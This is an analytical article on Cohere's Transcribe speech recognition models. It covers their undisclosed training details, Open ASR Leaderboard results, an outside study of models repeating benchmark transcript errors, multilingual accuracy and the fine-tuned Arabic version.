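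*NLE* uses noisier speech, with signal-to-noise ratios down to −5 decibels, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech. It adds noise with a probability of 25 percent and names the two collections the noise comes from. It also blanks out random stretches of time and frequency bands in the spectrogram, so the model has to fill the gaps from context. Cohere doesn't mention that technique or say how many of its recordings it altered.

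The noise that Cohere mixed into the training recordings contained no speech. It may help the model handle sounds like a blender or a passing car, but it doesn't train the model to ignore a conversation at the next table. The mixed recordings also always have words in their transcripts, so they don't teach the model to output nothing when nobody is speaking. Canary's training included noise-only recordings for that purpose.

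### Transcripts without punctuation

The punctuation setting in the prompt let Cohere keep training data whose transcripts lacked punctuation, which still teaches the encoder how words sound and the decoder how to spell them. The need for such a setting can vary widely between languages. Puvvada and colleagues report that all 6,100 hours of German in Canary's training data had punctuation, but only 1,400 of the 6,600 hours of Spanish and 1,800 of the 5,100 hours of French did.

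Developers can also have another model add the missing punctuation, as NVIDIA did for some of Canary's data. This provides more punctuated text but includes the other model's mistakes. The setting avoids those mistakes, but the model can learn punctuation only from the collections that have it. In a language where these collections are few or all of one kind, such as read-aloud books, the model's punctuation may be less reliable than its words.

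### What Cohere has not disclosed

Cohere says it concentrated on three fundamentals: the tokenizer, the optimization regime and the data mix. Of these, only the tokenizer is public.

| Not published | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|
| Nearly all data sources | Licences, speakers' consent, overlap with tests |
| Hours per language | Whether a weak language had too little data |
| Kind and amount of synthetic data | How much the model learned from other models' output |
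| Cleaning rules and balancing method | Whether they help, and whether they would work on other data |
| Optimizer settings and number of passes | Whether longer or different training would improve the model |
| Hardware and computing time | The cost and energy use of training |

The most important optimizer setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each gradient descent update moves the parameters. Puvvada and colleagues report that Canary's learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,500 updates and then gradually fell, and that the last 75,000 updates used a peak of 0.00002. *Reducing the Offline-Streaming Gap for Unified ASR Transducer with Consistency Regularization* (2026) trains a small Fast Conformer model on about 120,000 hours of speech from Granary, using 32 A100 processors for 100,000 steps, and also gives the learning rate.

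Small projects, at least, can also publish their data sources. *ufakzeka-kulak* lists each collection with its licence, number of recordings and hours, including one that contributed only 29 recordings totalling a tenth of an hour. Larger companies rarely publish this much detail. NVIDIA names Canary's public datasets, but 50,000 of the 81,500 hours of transcription data came from its own unnamed collections.

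Most of these gaps matter little to a business that only wants transcripts, since it can test the model on its own recordings. Recordings made after March 2026 are especially useful for this because they can't have been in the training data. The gaps matter more to researchers who want to know why Transcribe is accurate. They can copy the architecture exactly but don't have the training data, so they can't tell how much each contributes to the accuracy.

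The key points at the top of Cohere's Transcribe 2 announcement cover accuracy, speed, new features and availability, but not training. The new features suggest some changes to the training data. A model that offers a choice between word-for-word and tidied transcripts needs examples of both and some way to tell them apart, much as the March model needed labels for punctuation. Word timing requires training data that shows when each word occurs, which an ordinary transcript doesn't.

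## How accurate it is

Transcribe's best-known accuracy result is its average WER of 5.42 percent on English, which ranked it first among 86 models from 26 organizations on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026. Developers submit evaluation scripts and their own results, and Hugging Face runs the scripts before updating the ranking. Srivastav and colleagues list the same 5.42 percent that Cohere reported, so the figure doesn't depend only on Cohere's own testing.

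### The eight English tests

In March 2026 the English ranking used eight sets of recordings:

| Test | Recordings | Hours | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 9 | Spontaneous |
| Earnings-22 | Company earnings calls | 5 | Speeches and spontaneous |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 40 | Read and spontaneous |
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 5.4 | Read |
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 5.1 | Read |
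| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 | Speeches and spontaneous |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 | Speeches |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | 5 | Speeches |

Hugging Face cuts the test recordings into clips of at most 30 seconds, with a few exceptions. Transcribe accepts up to 35 seconds of audio at a time, so these tests almost never include the errors that can arise when its software splits a longer recording.

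The leaderboard's cleaning step removes fillers but not repeated words. If someone says "The the meeting with Dana starts at nine" and the reference transcript keeps the repeated "the", a model that writes it only once gets a deletion error, although many readers would prefer its version. The references for AMI, Earnings-22, GigaSpeech and TED-LIUM keep at least some hesitations and restarts, so scores on these tests partly depend on whether a model writes down every word or cleans up the speech.

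The ranking uses the plain average of the eight error rates. Transcribe's add up to 43.38, for an average of 5.42. The three hours of TED talks count as much as the 100 hours of SPGISpeech. This is reasonable, because weighting by hours would make the ranking depend mostly on financial meetings. A plain average also gives more influence to tests on which the models' error rates differ more. The spread is widest on AMI, where the nine models in Cohere's launch table range from 8.15 to 17.07 percent, compared with 1.25 to 2.08 percent on LibriSpeech clean.

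### The results at launch

The table gives the WER, in percent, of six of those nine models. Zoom Scribe v1 and ElevenLabs Scribe v2 are closed commercial services, and the other four have open weights. The last column gives Transcribe's place among all nine.

| Test | Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Place |
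|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 8.15 | 10.03 | 8.44 | 10.19 | 11.86 | 15.95 | 1 |
| Earnings-22 | 10.84 | 9.53 | 8.48 | 10.45 | 9.43 | 11.29 | 6 |
| GigaSpeech | 9.33 | 9.61 | 10.14 | 9.43 | 9.11 | 10.02 | 3 |
| LibriSpeech clean | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.54 | 2.01 | 1 |
| LibriSpeech other | 2.37 | 2.81 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.83 | 3.91 | 1 |
| SPGISpeech | 3.08 | 1.59 | 3.89 | 1.90 | 2.68 | 2.94 | 8 |
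| TED-LIUM | 2.49 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 2.71 | 2.37 | 3.86 | 3 |
| VoxPopuli | 5.87 | 5.37 | 5.84 | 5.66 | 6.80 | 9.54 | 4 |
| **Average** | **5.42** | **5.47** | **5.52** | **5.63** | **5.83** | **7.44** | **1** |
| Average without AMI | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.10 | 4.98 | 4.97 | 6.22 | 4 |

Transcribe leads Zoom by 0.05 points, or one fewer error per 2,000 words, and Granite by one fewer error per 1,000. Differences this small are a poor guide to which model would do better on someone's own recordings.

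Transcribe's first place depends heavily on AMI, one of the eight tests. It makes 19 percent fewer errors on AMI than Zoom's model, and without that test it would be fourth, behind Zoom, ElevenLabs and Canary Qwen. Removing any one of the other seven tests leaves it first or second, at most 0.05 points behind the leader. Granite is nearly as good as Transcribe on AMI but worse on most of the other tests.

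None of this makes the AMI result an artifact. Cohere sells the model partly for transcribing meetings, which, with their interruptions and unfinished sentences, are arguably closer to ordinary use than audiobooks are. A buyer who wants to transcribe meetings has more reason to look at the 8.15 than the 5.42. Part of the lead may come from transcription style, though. If ElevenLabs' and OpenAI's models drop more repetitions than Transcribe does, they would be marked wrong on AMI for leaving out words they recognized correctly.

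On SPGISpeech, a collection of financial calls, Transcribe makes almost twice as many errors as Zoom's model. It also does worse than Whisper, which beats it on no other test. Training data is a likelier explanation than trouble with the sound of the calls, since Transcribe does so well on meetings. SPGISpeech comes with a large training portion, and a model trained on it learns how its transcribers write figures and tidy up sentences. Srivastav and colleagues list the collection as available under a user agreement instead of an ordinary open licence. Cohere may have left it out for that reason, but the company hasn't said.

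Weighting each test by its hours would drop Transcribe to sixth of the nine, with 5.0 percent against 4.3 for Zoom. More than half of those hours are SPGISpeech, so this average would mainly reflect how well models do on financial calls. The ranking at the top of the leaderboard depends partly on which tests Hugging Face picked and how it combines them.

Some of the comparisons are more reliable. Transcribe has a lower WER than Whisper large-v3 on seven of the eight tests and makes 27 percent fewer errors on average, or 19 percent fewer without AMI. It has the lowest WER of all nine models on both LibriSpeech sets, although its lead over Granite on the clean set is fewer than 100 errors in roughly 50,000 words.

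TED-LIUM offers a small check against contamination, the presence of test recordings in a model's training data. Its licence forbids commercial use, which gives developers of commercial models a legal reason not to train on it. Srivastav and colleagues include it partly for this reason. Transcribe ranks third on TED-LIUM, 0.21 points behind the best model. If its other scores came mainly from memorized recordings, it would probably have done much worse on TED-LIUM.

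### Longer recordings

The leaderboard has a separate English ranking for recordings longer than 30 seconds, where Transcribe's average WER is 9.73 percent. In the selected results Srivastav and colleagues publish, this is the best of any open model, ahead of NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 at 10.7 and Whisper large-v3 at 11.2. Four closed services do better: ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (7.32), AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro (8.34), Speechmatics Enhanced (8.80) and RevAI Fusion (9.54).

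ElevenLabs' model is 0.41 points behind Transcribe on short clips and 2.41 points ahead on long recordings, where it makes a quarter fewer errors. One possible reason is that Transcribe processes each piece of a recording separately, while a commercial service may use longer pieces or carry context from one to the next. Srivastav and colleagues also mention specialized fine-tuning and the treatment of hesitations, but say the exact reasons are unknown.

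The choice of recordings probably matters too. The long-form ranking averages four collections: Earnings-21, Earnings-22, the TED talks and CORAAL, a set of interviews with African American speakers. Half of the average comes from company earnings calls, and Transcribe ranked only sixth of nine on the short clips from Earnings-22. It might have trailed the closed services on these calls even if the recordings didn't have to be cut into shorter pieces.

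For a business with hour-long calls, these results matter more than the short-clip ranking. They weaken Cohere's case that companies can run an open model themselves without getting worse transcripts. Transcribe did narrow the gap, since the best open alternatives in the selection make about 10 percent more errors.

### Human judgments

Cohere also had trained annotators choose the better of two transcripts of the same real-world recording, one from Transcribe and one from a competitor. They mainly considered whether a transcript preserved the meaning, but also whether it avoided invented words, got names right, and was verbatim and suitably formatted.

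Cohere reports that annotators preferred Transcribe overall in English. Unlike the leaderboard, annotators can treat a wrong name as a worse error than a wrong article, and can consider punctuation. Cohere takes the agreement between the annotators and the leaderboard as a sign that the improvement carries over to practical use.

The evidence that annotators prefer Transcribe is thin. Cohere presents the win rates only in a chart, which counts 50 percent or more as a preference for Transcribe, even though exactly 50 percent would be a tie. In the accompanying text, Cohere doesn't give the number of recordings or annotators, or any margins of error. It also doesn't explain how it chose the recordings, how it scored transcripts that an annotator liked equally, or whether annotators knew which model had produced each transcript.

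The number of comparisons makes a big difference. If annotators prefer one model in a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

For a win rate of 60 percent, this gives a range of 50 to 70 percent with 100 comparisons and 57 to 63 percent with 1,000. The smaller test would barely distinguish the model from an equal competitor. The choice of recordings also matters, because a developer who picks audio similar to its training data will tend to get better win rates.

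### Repeating the tests' mistakes

The most detailed outside study of Transcribe's scores comes from Hume AI, a voice AI company. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models, including Transcribe, for behaviors that improve scores on public tests without improving transcription. They looked at places where the recording doesn't support the reference transcript. A model that outputs the reference's wording there must be getting it from something other than the words in the recording.

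VoxPopuli's reference transcripts contain many errors. To find them, the team had four models transcribe the test clips and flagged each place where all four agreed with each other but differed from the reference. This produced 1,113 suspected errors in 745 clips, which is 40 percent of the clips, and they affect about 3 percent of the words. In a subset that people had checked by hand, the annotators had also marked 93 percent of the suspected errors.

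In one clip, a speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you". Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, the post that accompanies the study, show what each model wrote. Six of the eleven, including Transcribe, left out the thanks. In another clip the speaker says "one thousand six hundred amendments", the reference has "more than 1 amendments", and Transcribe also wrote "more than 1 amendments". (European Union documents write the number as "1 600", with a space, so the second half may have got lost when someone processed the transcripts.)

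Both errors would be very odd coincidences. The researchers then made synthetic versions of the sentence with "Thank you" in different voices. Transcribe still omitted "Thank you" when the voice was a copy of the original speaker's, but included it when the voice was a copy of a parliamentary speaker's, recorded after all the models had been trained. All eleven models included it when the voice was a generic synthetic one. Transcribe can evidently recognize the words, but something about the voice or the sound of the original recording leads it to omit them.

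Some models repeated 18 to 30 percent of the suspected errors in the reference transcripts. These models also had the lowest WER on VoxPopuli.

Another test silenced the numbers in recordings and checked whether models wrote them anyway. Some numbers are easy to guess from the surrounding words, so Lebryk and colleagues also measured how much the remaining sound contributed:

λ = [ln P(r | x) − ln P(r | x₀)] / c

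Here r is the text being scored, x is the recording, x₀ is the same recording with all sound removed, and c is the number of characters in r. The model receives the correct surrounding text in both cases. Suppose it gives the silenced year "2011" a probability of 2 percent with x₀ and 20 percent with x. Then λ = ln(10) / 4, or about 0.58. A positive value means that the rest of the recording raised the probability the model gave the number, even though the number itself is inaudible. On LibriSpeech, some of the best-scoring models wrote the exact silenced number in roughly 30 to 40 percent of cases. Several models did so less often on newly recorded audiobooks.

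The last test used words with two spellings that sound the same. Some LibriSpeech references have "any one" and others "anyone", and writing the wrong one counts as two errors, a substitution and a deletion or insertion. VoxPopuli always has "Mr", while LibriSpeech always has "Mister". Several models switched spellings to match the references more often than chance would allow, rather than using one form everywhere. Some did so with about 90 percent accuracy for "Mr" and "Mister".

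Other experiments suggest that the surrounding audio triggers this behavior. When the researchers cut a clip to a short window around the disputed words, models often transcribed them correctly. Adding eight seconds of real VoxPopuli audio to the end of a synthetic clip could bring the mistake back. Changing a model's internal vectors along a single direction could also switch the behavior on or off.

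A model could learn to leave out "Thank you" without cheating or even encountering the test recordings. If the transcripts in VoxPopuli's training portion also omit the phrase, ordinary cross-entropy training rewards a model for dropping it whenever a recording sounds like the European Parliament. Cohere's check for overlapping recordings would not have caught this. The habit carries over to the test portion more easily because, in the Hugging Face version, 40 percent of the speakers there also appear in the training portion. Cohere hasn't said whether it trained on VoxPopuli, but the results would be hard to explain if it hadn't.

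Repeating errors in the VoxPopuli reference transcripts may lower Transcribe's average error rate across the eight tests by 0.07 to 0.11 points. This assumes that about 3 percent of the words have a reference error and that the model repeats 18 to 30 percent of these, which avoids counted errors on 0.5 to 0.9 percent of the words. This is a rough upper estimate for VoxPopuli, since a transcriber working only from the audio would sometimes make the same mistake as the reference, but similar behavior on LibriSpeech and other tests could add to it. The effect is small compared with Transcribe's lead over Whisper, which didn't leave out the thanks, but larger than its lead over Zoom's model, which wasn't in the study. Canary Qwen and a later version of Granite behaved in the same way as Transcribe, so correcting for the effect might not change the order of these three models.

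The study found that the models mostly transcribe faithfully outside the public tests, so ordinary users have little reason to fear that Transcribe will drop polite phrases from a sales call. The problem mainly distorts the ranking. It also means that WER on VoxPopuli cannot meaningfully fall below about 3 percent, which is what a perfect transcript would get. A model that scored lower would have to be reproducing mistakes in the reference transcripts.

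### Accents, private recordings and exact values

Hugging Face had begun to address the problem before the study came out. In May 2026 it added English test recordings that developers can't download, according to its *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). "Benchmaxxing" is slang for tuning a model to a test. Two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied eleven sets totaling about 30 hours. About a third is read speech and the rest is conversation, and the speakers have American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents.

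Hugging Face runs the models on these recordings itself and publishes only combined results, such as averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. Separate scores for each set would make it easier for developers to work out what kind of training data would raise them. The overall private average gives the two companies equal weight to reduce the advantage of training on data from one of them.

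The private sets have problems too. Wei Chu, a researcher who commented on the announcement, pointed out that both suppliers sell speech data to developers for training. Hugging Face had asked them not to sell the test recordings, but training on similar recordings from the same supplier could still raise a model's score. Hugging Face therefore left the private sets out of the default average, so users have to switch them on. The default ranking, in which Transcribe came first, still used only public recordings after the change. In August the leaderboard also got a "Benchmark fitting" tab, which shows how often each model repeats VoxPopuli's errors and switches spellings to suit a test.

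The separate results for accents matter because a model can do well on average but poorly for some speakers. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) presents 129 hours of role-played calls between customers and agents, covering fourteen English accents and sixteen kinds of request. The creators made new recordings, so the calls are unlikely to be in any model's training data. Among the recent open models they tested, even those with good averages had a large gap between their best and worst accents. Most models also did best when people, rather than software, had divided the calls into segments. Transcribe divides recordings by searching for the quietest tenth of a second, a simple method that may well lose some accuracy on such calls.

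*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), also from Hume AI, takes a similar approach with more conditions. It reports results separately for native and non-native speakers, for happy, sad and angry speech, for speech over music or crowd noise, and for conversations in which people talk over each other. It concludes that these conditions expose failures that tests on clean speech miss. The leaderboard's public sets include some of these conditions, in AMI and Earnings-22, but a single average can't show whether a model makes most of its errors on one group of speakers.

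Another weakness of WER is that it treats every word equally. The newest addition to the leaderboard addresses this. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 recordings of workplace speech that contain 1,482 values a program would need to get exactly right, such as email addresses, account numbers, file paths and amounts of money. A language model checks whether each value can be recovered from the transcript. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both have a WER of about 10 percent on these recordings, but Whisper preserves 87.3 percent of the values and Parakeet only 78.8 percent. For someone who wants to use Transcribe to start automated tasks by voice, one of the uses Cohere proposes, this score would be more informative than its average WER.

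### Transcribe 2 and its current rivals

Transcribe 2 has replaced the March model as Cohere's most accurate recognizer. In its announcement of 7 December 2026, Cohere describes it as the most accurate open-weight model on the Open ASR Leaderboard and reports 30 percent fewer English errors than the March model. If that reduction applied to the eight tests used in March, the average error rate would fall from 5.42 to about 3.8 percent, a much larger difference than those between the leading models at the March launch. But the leaderboard has changed since then, so the old and new averages may not cover the same recordings.

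According to Local Model Watch, the documentation for Transcribe 2 describes its accuracy as close to that of commercial services, which suggests that at least one closed service is now ahead of it. When the March model came out, it led all open and closed models on the English short-clip ranking. The field moved so quickly over nine months that Cohere apparently lost the overall lead despite improving its model a good deal.

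Cohere also says that Transcribe 2 leads the Far-field ASR Leaderboard, which tests models on speech recorded far from the microphone, and that it handles noise, echoes, accents and specialist vocabulary well. Far-field tests are a useful addition because a microphone in the middle of a conference table picks up much more of the room than a headset does. Cohere added background noise when training the March model but didn't mention adding echoes.

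The choice between verbatim and clean transcripts in Transcribe 2 may also affect its scores. Verbatim transcripts should do better on AMI, where the reference keeps repetitions, and clean ones should do better on test sets where the transcribers cleaned up the speech. A fair comparison with the March model would use one setting throughout.

Developers of closed rivals tend to announce results on different tests. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) reports first place for accuracy among 32 models on a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That ranking covers streaming models, which transcribe while someone is still speaking, whereas Transcribe needs the whole clip before it can start. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, published on 1 December, compares its larger model with Microsoft AI Transcribe 2, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, ElevenLabs Scribe v2 and OpenAI's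 GPT Transcribe on read speech in 45 languages. On average, Mistral's model matches Microsoft's and beats the other three, but an average over so many languages is weak evidence of accuracy in English.

Mistral's recognizers use pretrained language models to write the transcript, and Mistral found that starting from a larger one improved the spelling of the names of medications, places and well-known people. Transcribe's small decoder has never learned from text alone, so specialist names are a plausible weak point. The eight public tests contain relatively few such names, and WER gives them no extra weight, so a model could do poorly on drug names and still rank near the top.

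## The fourteen languages

Besides English, Transcribe covers eight European languages (French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch and Polish), four Asian ones (Mandarin Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese) and Arabic. The only reason Cohere gives for choosing them is that all fourteen are "enterprise-critical". That presumably refers to where its customers do business, because the number of speakers can't explain why the list includes Greek (roughly 13 million) but not Hindi (several hundred million).

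### A short list or a long one

Other open models support from a few languages to more than a thousand. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), which surveyed the most-downloaded speech recognition models on Hugging Face, lists four languages for Fun-ASR Nano, 40 for Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe and 1,198 for a version of MMS.

The argument for supporting few languages is that languages compete for a model's limited parameters. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) call this the "curse of multilinguality" in *BuzzASR*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Whisper large-v3 for each of 102 languages, and the best copy beat the original in 77 of them. The median character error rate fell from 15.5 to 7.6 percent. The gains were largest in languages that Whisper already handled badly, so the experiment is weaker evidence about languages with plenty of training data, such as German.

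The English leaderboard allows a rough check. These are Srivastav and colleagues' figures from March 2026:

| Model | Languages | English WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 1 | 6.05 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 25 | 6.32 |
| Canary 1B | 4 | 6.50 |
| Canary 1B v2 | 25 | 7.15 |
| Transcribe | 14 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 52 | 5.76 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 90+ | 5.83 |
| Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2 | 1,676 | 8.14 |

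Both NVIDIA models got worse at English when they gained languages, Parakeet by 4 percent and Canary by 10. However, Canary v2 is three times as fast as its predecessor, so other things must have changed too. Qwen3-ASR covers almost four times as many languages as Transcribe and makes only 6 percent more errors in English. In November 2026 the company Reson8 released an open model with half a billion parameters, more than 40 languages and automatic language detection. Reson8's *Rumble-2-Flash* (2026) describes it as competitive with models 3 to 60 times its size. Adding languages seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, but not so much that Cohere had to stop at fourteen.

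Transcribe doesn't support Turkish or Swedish, so a company with an office in Istanbul or Stockholm would have to run a second model or fine-tune Transcribe, which is possible because its weights are open. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* points out that a model must first be able to accept a new language and spell it. Transcribe can already spell anything through byte fallback, so a developer would mainly need a token for the new language and a modest amount of transcribed speech. Singh and colleagues cite earlier projects that halved word error rates in poorly covered languages with less than ten hours of recordings.

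### Naming the language

Users of Transcribe pass a two-letter code with each recording, such as "fr" for French or "el" for Greek, and the software puts the matching token into the decoder's prompt. Cohere trained the model for audio in a single language, with this token in the prompt.

Only the decoder receives the language tag. The encoder processes all fourteen languages from the audio alone, so its vectors probably contain enough information to tell Polish from Portuguese. But the decoder never had to identify the language in training, because the prompt always supplied it. Whisper's developers trained their decoder to predict the language token, which gives Whisper a built-in language detector.

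If a German speaker says "Das Meeting mit Dana beginnt um neun" and the user has left the language code on English, the decoder's behavior is hard to predict because training included no examples of German speech tagged as English. It might write correct German, write English words that sound similar, or translate the sentence into English. The last two are the most troublesome because the output could be fluent English and the software would not flag a problem.

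A separate language identification program can choose the tag. Developers could also try several tags and keep the transcript with the highest average probability per token. The encoder would have to run only once, so a company whose callers speak either French or Dutch could try both tags with little delay. This might work less well for similar languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, because the wrong tag could still produce a fairly probable transcript.

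French speech with some English terms is a milder problem. In "On a un meeting avec Dana, je t'envoie le deck", the tag is right for most of the sentence. "Meeting" is common in French offices, so the French training transcripts probably contain it, and the two languages share an alphabet. Cohere didn't train Transcribe for this kind of mixing, called code-switching. It has seen the model handle English mixed with another language, but Cohere Labs calls the performance on such audio "inconsistent". Rarer English expressions are probably riskier, because the decoder may replace them with French words that sound similar.

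WER is a poor guide to this kind of error. If a speaker says 100 words, five of them English, and the model gets all the French right and all the English wrong, WER is only 5 percent. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found this pattern in speech that mixes English and Yoruba. Two systems with practically the same WER behaved differently at the points where speakers changed language. The researchers had also planned to test a Cohere transcription model but couldn't get access to it. (Transcribe is free to download, but Hugging Face requires users to request access first.)

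*CoSE-E* (2026) tests business speech that mixes English with Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Mistral's Voxtral has a WER of 6.0 percent on the French recordings and 5.9 percent on the Canadian French, so some current models transcribe such speech accurately. Every model in the test had to detect the language automatically, which Transcribe can't do.

A meeting held in two languages is the hardest case. In Cohere Labs' code examples, the user gives one language code for the whole recording, and the software applies it to every piece of up to 35 seconds. If an hour-long meeting switches from English to German after 20 minutes and the user gives the code for English, two thirds of the recording will have the wrong tag. Cutting the recording at the switch and transcribing the two parts separately solves this. If the speakers change language every few sentences, someone has to find every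 switch, and a two-word reply gives a language identifier very little audio to work with. A model with its own language detection is the better choice for such meetings.

### Accuracy outside English

Cohere tested the model in each language on whichever of FLEURS, Common Voice 17.0, Multilingual LibriSpeech (MLS) and Wenet cover it. Wenet is presumably WenetSpeech, a collection of Mandarin speech from YouTube and podcasts.

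Cohere reports that Transcribe matches or beats the best open model in each of the thirteen languages, but gives the error rates only in a chart. All the collections except Wenet consist of read speech, so the results are weak evidence of how well Transcribe would handle a meeting in Polish or a phone call in Korean.

The multilingual part of the Open ASR Leaderboard gives exact figures for five languages. It tests models on read speech from FLEURS, MLS (except for German) and CoVoST-2. Transcribe ranked fourth overall and second among open models when it came out. The table gives WER in percent, again from Srivastav and colleagues.

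| Model | German | French | Italian | Spanish | Portuguese | Average | RTFx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.27 | 3.28 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 2.67 | – |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 2.34 | 3.74 | 3.94 | 2.34 | 3.63 | 3.23 | – |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 3.01 | 4.13 | 3.91 | 3.04 | 4.40 | 3.70 | 42 |
| Transcribe | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.44 | 2.81 | 5.60 | 3.83 | 491 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.26 | 6.36 | 4.69 | 3.65 | 4.96 | 4.81 | 111 |

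Transcribe is the best open model in French, Italian and Spanish. In German and Portuguese, Voxtral Small makes over 20 percent fewer errors, which conflicts with Cohere's claim that no open model beats Transcribe in any of the thirteen languages. Cohere ran somewhat different tests, which may explain the discrepancy. Voxtral Small has about twelve times as many parameters and runs at less than a tenth of the speed, so few users would choose it for a modest gain. Still, Transcribe is weak in Portuguese, where even Whisper is better and Transcribe ranks eighth of the thirteen models that Srivastav and colleagues list.

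Cohere also asked annotators to compare transcripts in some of the languages. It reports strong results against open competitors, again only in a chart. Digital Today cites a TechCrunch report that Transcribe did relatively worse in Portuguese, German and Spanish. The leaderboard supports this for Portuguese and German but not for Spanish.

### Why error rates can't be compared across languages

Transcribe's WER is twice as high in Portuguese as in Spanish. The Portuguese recordings seem harder, because other models also make more errors on them, but not by enough to explain the whole difference. Whisper's WER is 1.4 times as high in Portuguese as in Spanish, and ElevenLabs' is 1.2 times as high.

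Word length also affects WER. If a model gets 1 percent of letters wrong at random, a four-letter word has a 3.9 percent chance of containing an error, and an eight-letter word has a 7.7 percent chance. A language with long words will therefore have a higher WER even if the model recognizes its sounds equally well. Vietnamese has an advantage because it is written with a space after every syllable, so *cuộc họp* ("meeting") counts as two words.

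For this reason, Singh and colleagues prefer CER for comparing languages, as does *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*. CER is fairer among languages that use an alphabet, but a Chinese character stands for a whole syllable, while a Latin letter stands for roughly one sound, so one misheard syllable might change one character in Chinese and three letters in Polish.

The two measures also have no fixed conversion between them. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) tested Whisper on seven languages and found WERs mostly between 25 and 30 percent. Mandarin, measured by CER, had a much lower error rate, probably because of the measure. But Japanese, also measured by CER, had a high error rate because the model left out so much text. The safest comparison is between different models on the same recordings in the same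 language.

### Transcribe Arabic

Arabic was the first language to get its own version of the model. More than 300 million people speak it natively, in about 30 varieties, but most formal writing uses Modern Standard Arabic, which differs considerably from everyday speech. A recognizer trained mainly on formal speech may fail on a conversation in Riyadh or Casablanca, or may replace the speakers' words with their Modern Standard Arabic equivalents.

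Cohere released Transcribe Arabic on 7 July 2026. In the same week, it agreed to develop Arabic models with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, according to Middle East AI News' *Cohere launches high accuracy Arabic transcription model*.

Cohere fine-tuned the March model on Arabic dialects, professional vocabulary, code-switching and varied recording conditions, but doesn't say how many hours of audio it used. The architecture, size and cross-entropy loss stayed the same. The new model supports only Arabic and English, including English with an Arabic accent.

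The Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard averages six tests. These are the WERs, in percent, from Cohere's documentation for the model:

| Test | Kind of speech | Transcribe | Transcribe Arabic | OmniASR LLM 7B | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | Saudi dialects | 60.11 | 37.47 | 41.61 | 55.96 |
| Common Voice | Volunteers | 8.17 | 5.82 | 8.75 | 17.83 |
| MASC, clean | YouTube | 8.66 | 19.60 | 19.69 | 24.66 |
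| MASC, noisy | YouTube | 19.01 | 27.07 | 29.29 | 34.63 |
| MGB-2 | Television | 25.33 | 15.54 | 14.13 | 16.26 |
| Casablanca | Conversation in eight dialects | 62.71 | 49.71 | 56.46 | 71.81 |
| **Average** | | **30.67** | **25.87** | **28.32** | **36.86** |

(Cohere's announcement gives 15.54 for the clean part of MASC. That must be a misprint, since only 19.60 produces the published average.)

Transcribe Arabic had the lowest average error rate of any open model in July, ahead of Meta's much larger OmniASR. Cohere says it came first on four of the six tests, but according to the documentation, it came first on three if the March model counts as a competitor and five if it doesn't.

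The March model does badly on Saudi speech and conversation, but on the clean part of MASC it makes fewer than half as many errors as any other model in Cohere's documentation. The most likely explanation is that its training data included other MASC recordings. *Arab Voices* (2026) describes the MASC transcripts as captions from the YouTube videos and says that some may be misaligned with the audio. A model that had learned the patterns in these captions would score better without recognizing more words, much as several models do on VoxPopuli. Further training on other data would weaken those learned patterns, so Transcribe Arabic's higher error rates on MASC don't necessarily mean that it is worse at transcribing YouTube videos. On the other four tests, the average error rate falls from 39.1 to 27.1 percent, a 31 percent reduction.

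The Common Voice figures also need caution. *Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard* (2024), which introduced the ranking, warns that each release of Common Voice splits the recordings into new training and test sets, so a model trained on an older release may have trained on some of the current test recordings. In the paper's assessment, the effect on the ranking is small.

Cohere's examples show more clearly what fine-tuning changed. In one, a Gulf Arabic speaker asks how to submit an "annual leave" request in the "HRIS" system. The March model leaves out "annual leave", spells HRIS in Arabic letters and drops the question about which menus to choose. Whisper keeps the English terms but replaces much of the Gulf wording with standard Arabic. Transcribe Arabic makes only three errors in 51 words, a WER of 5.9 percent. Two come from a single extra space that splits one word into two, and the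 third is a missing "and".

In another example, the March model writes "internally" in Arabic letters and produces a word that begins in Arabic script and ends in "ustomer". The decoder evidently didn't write English consistently under an Arabic tag. Cohere picked these examples, so they don't show how common such failures are, but the results on SADA also suggest missing text. The March model's WER on that dataset is only slightly higher than Whisper's, but its CER is 45 percent compared with Whisper's 35. Dropping or replacing whole phrases causes many more character errors than misspelling words does.

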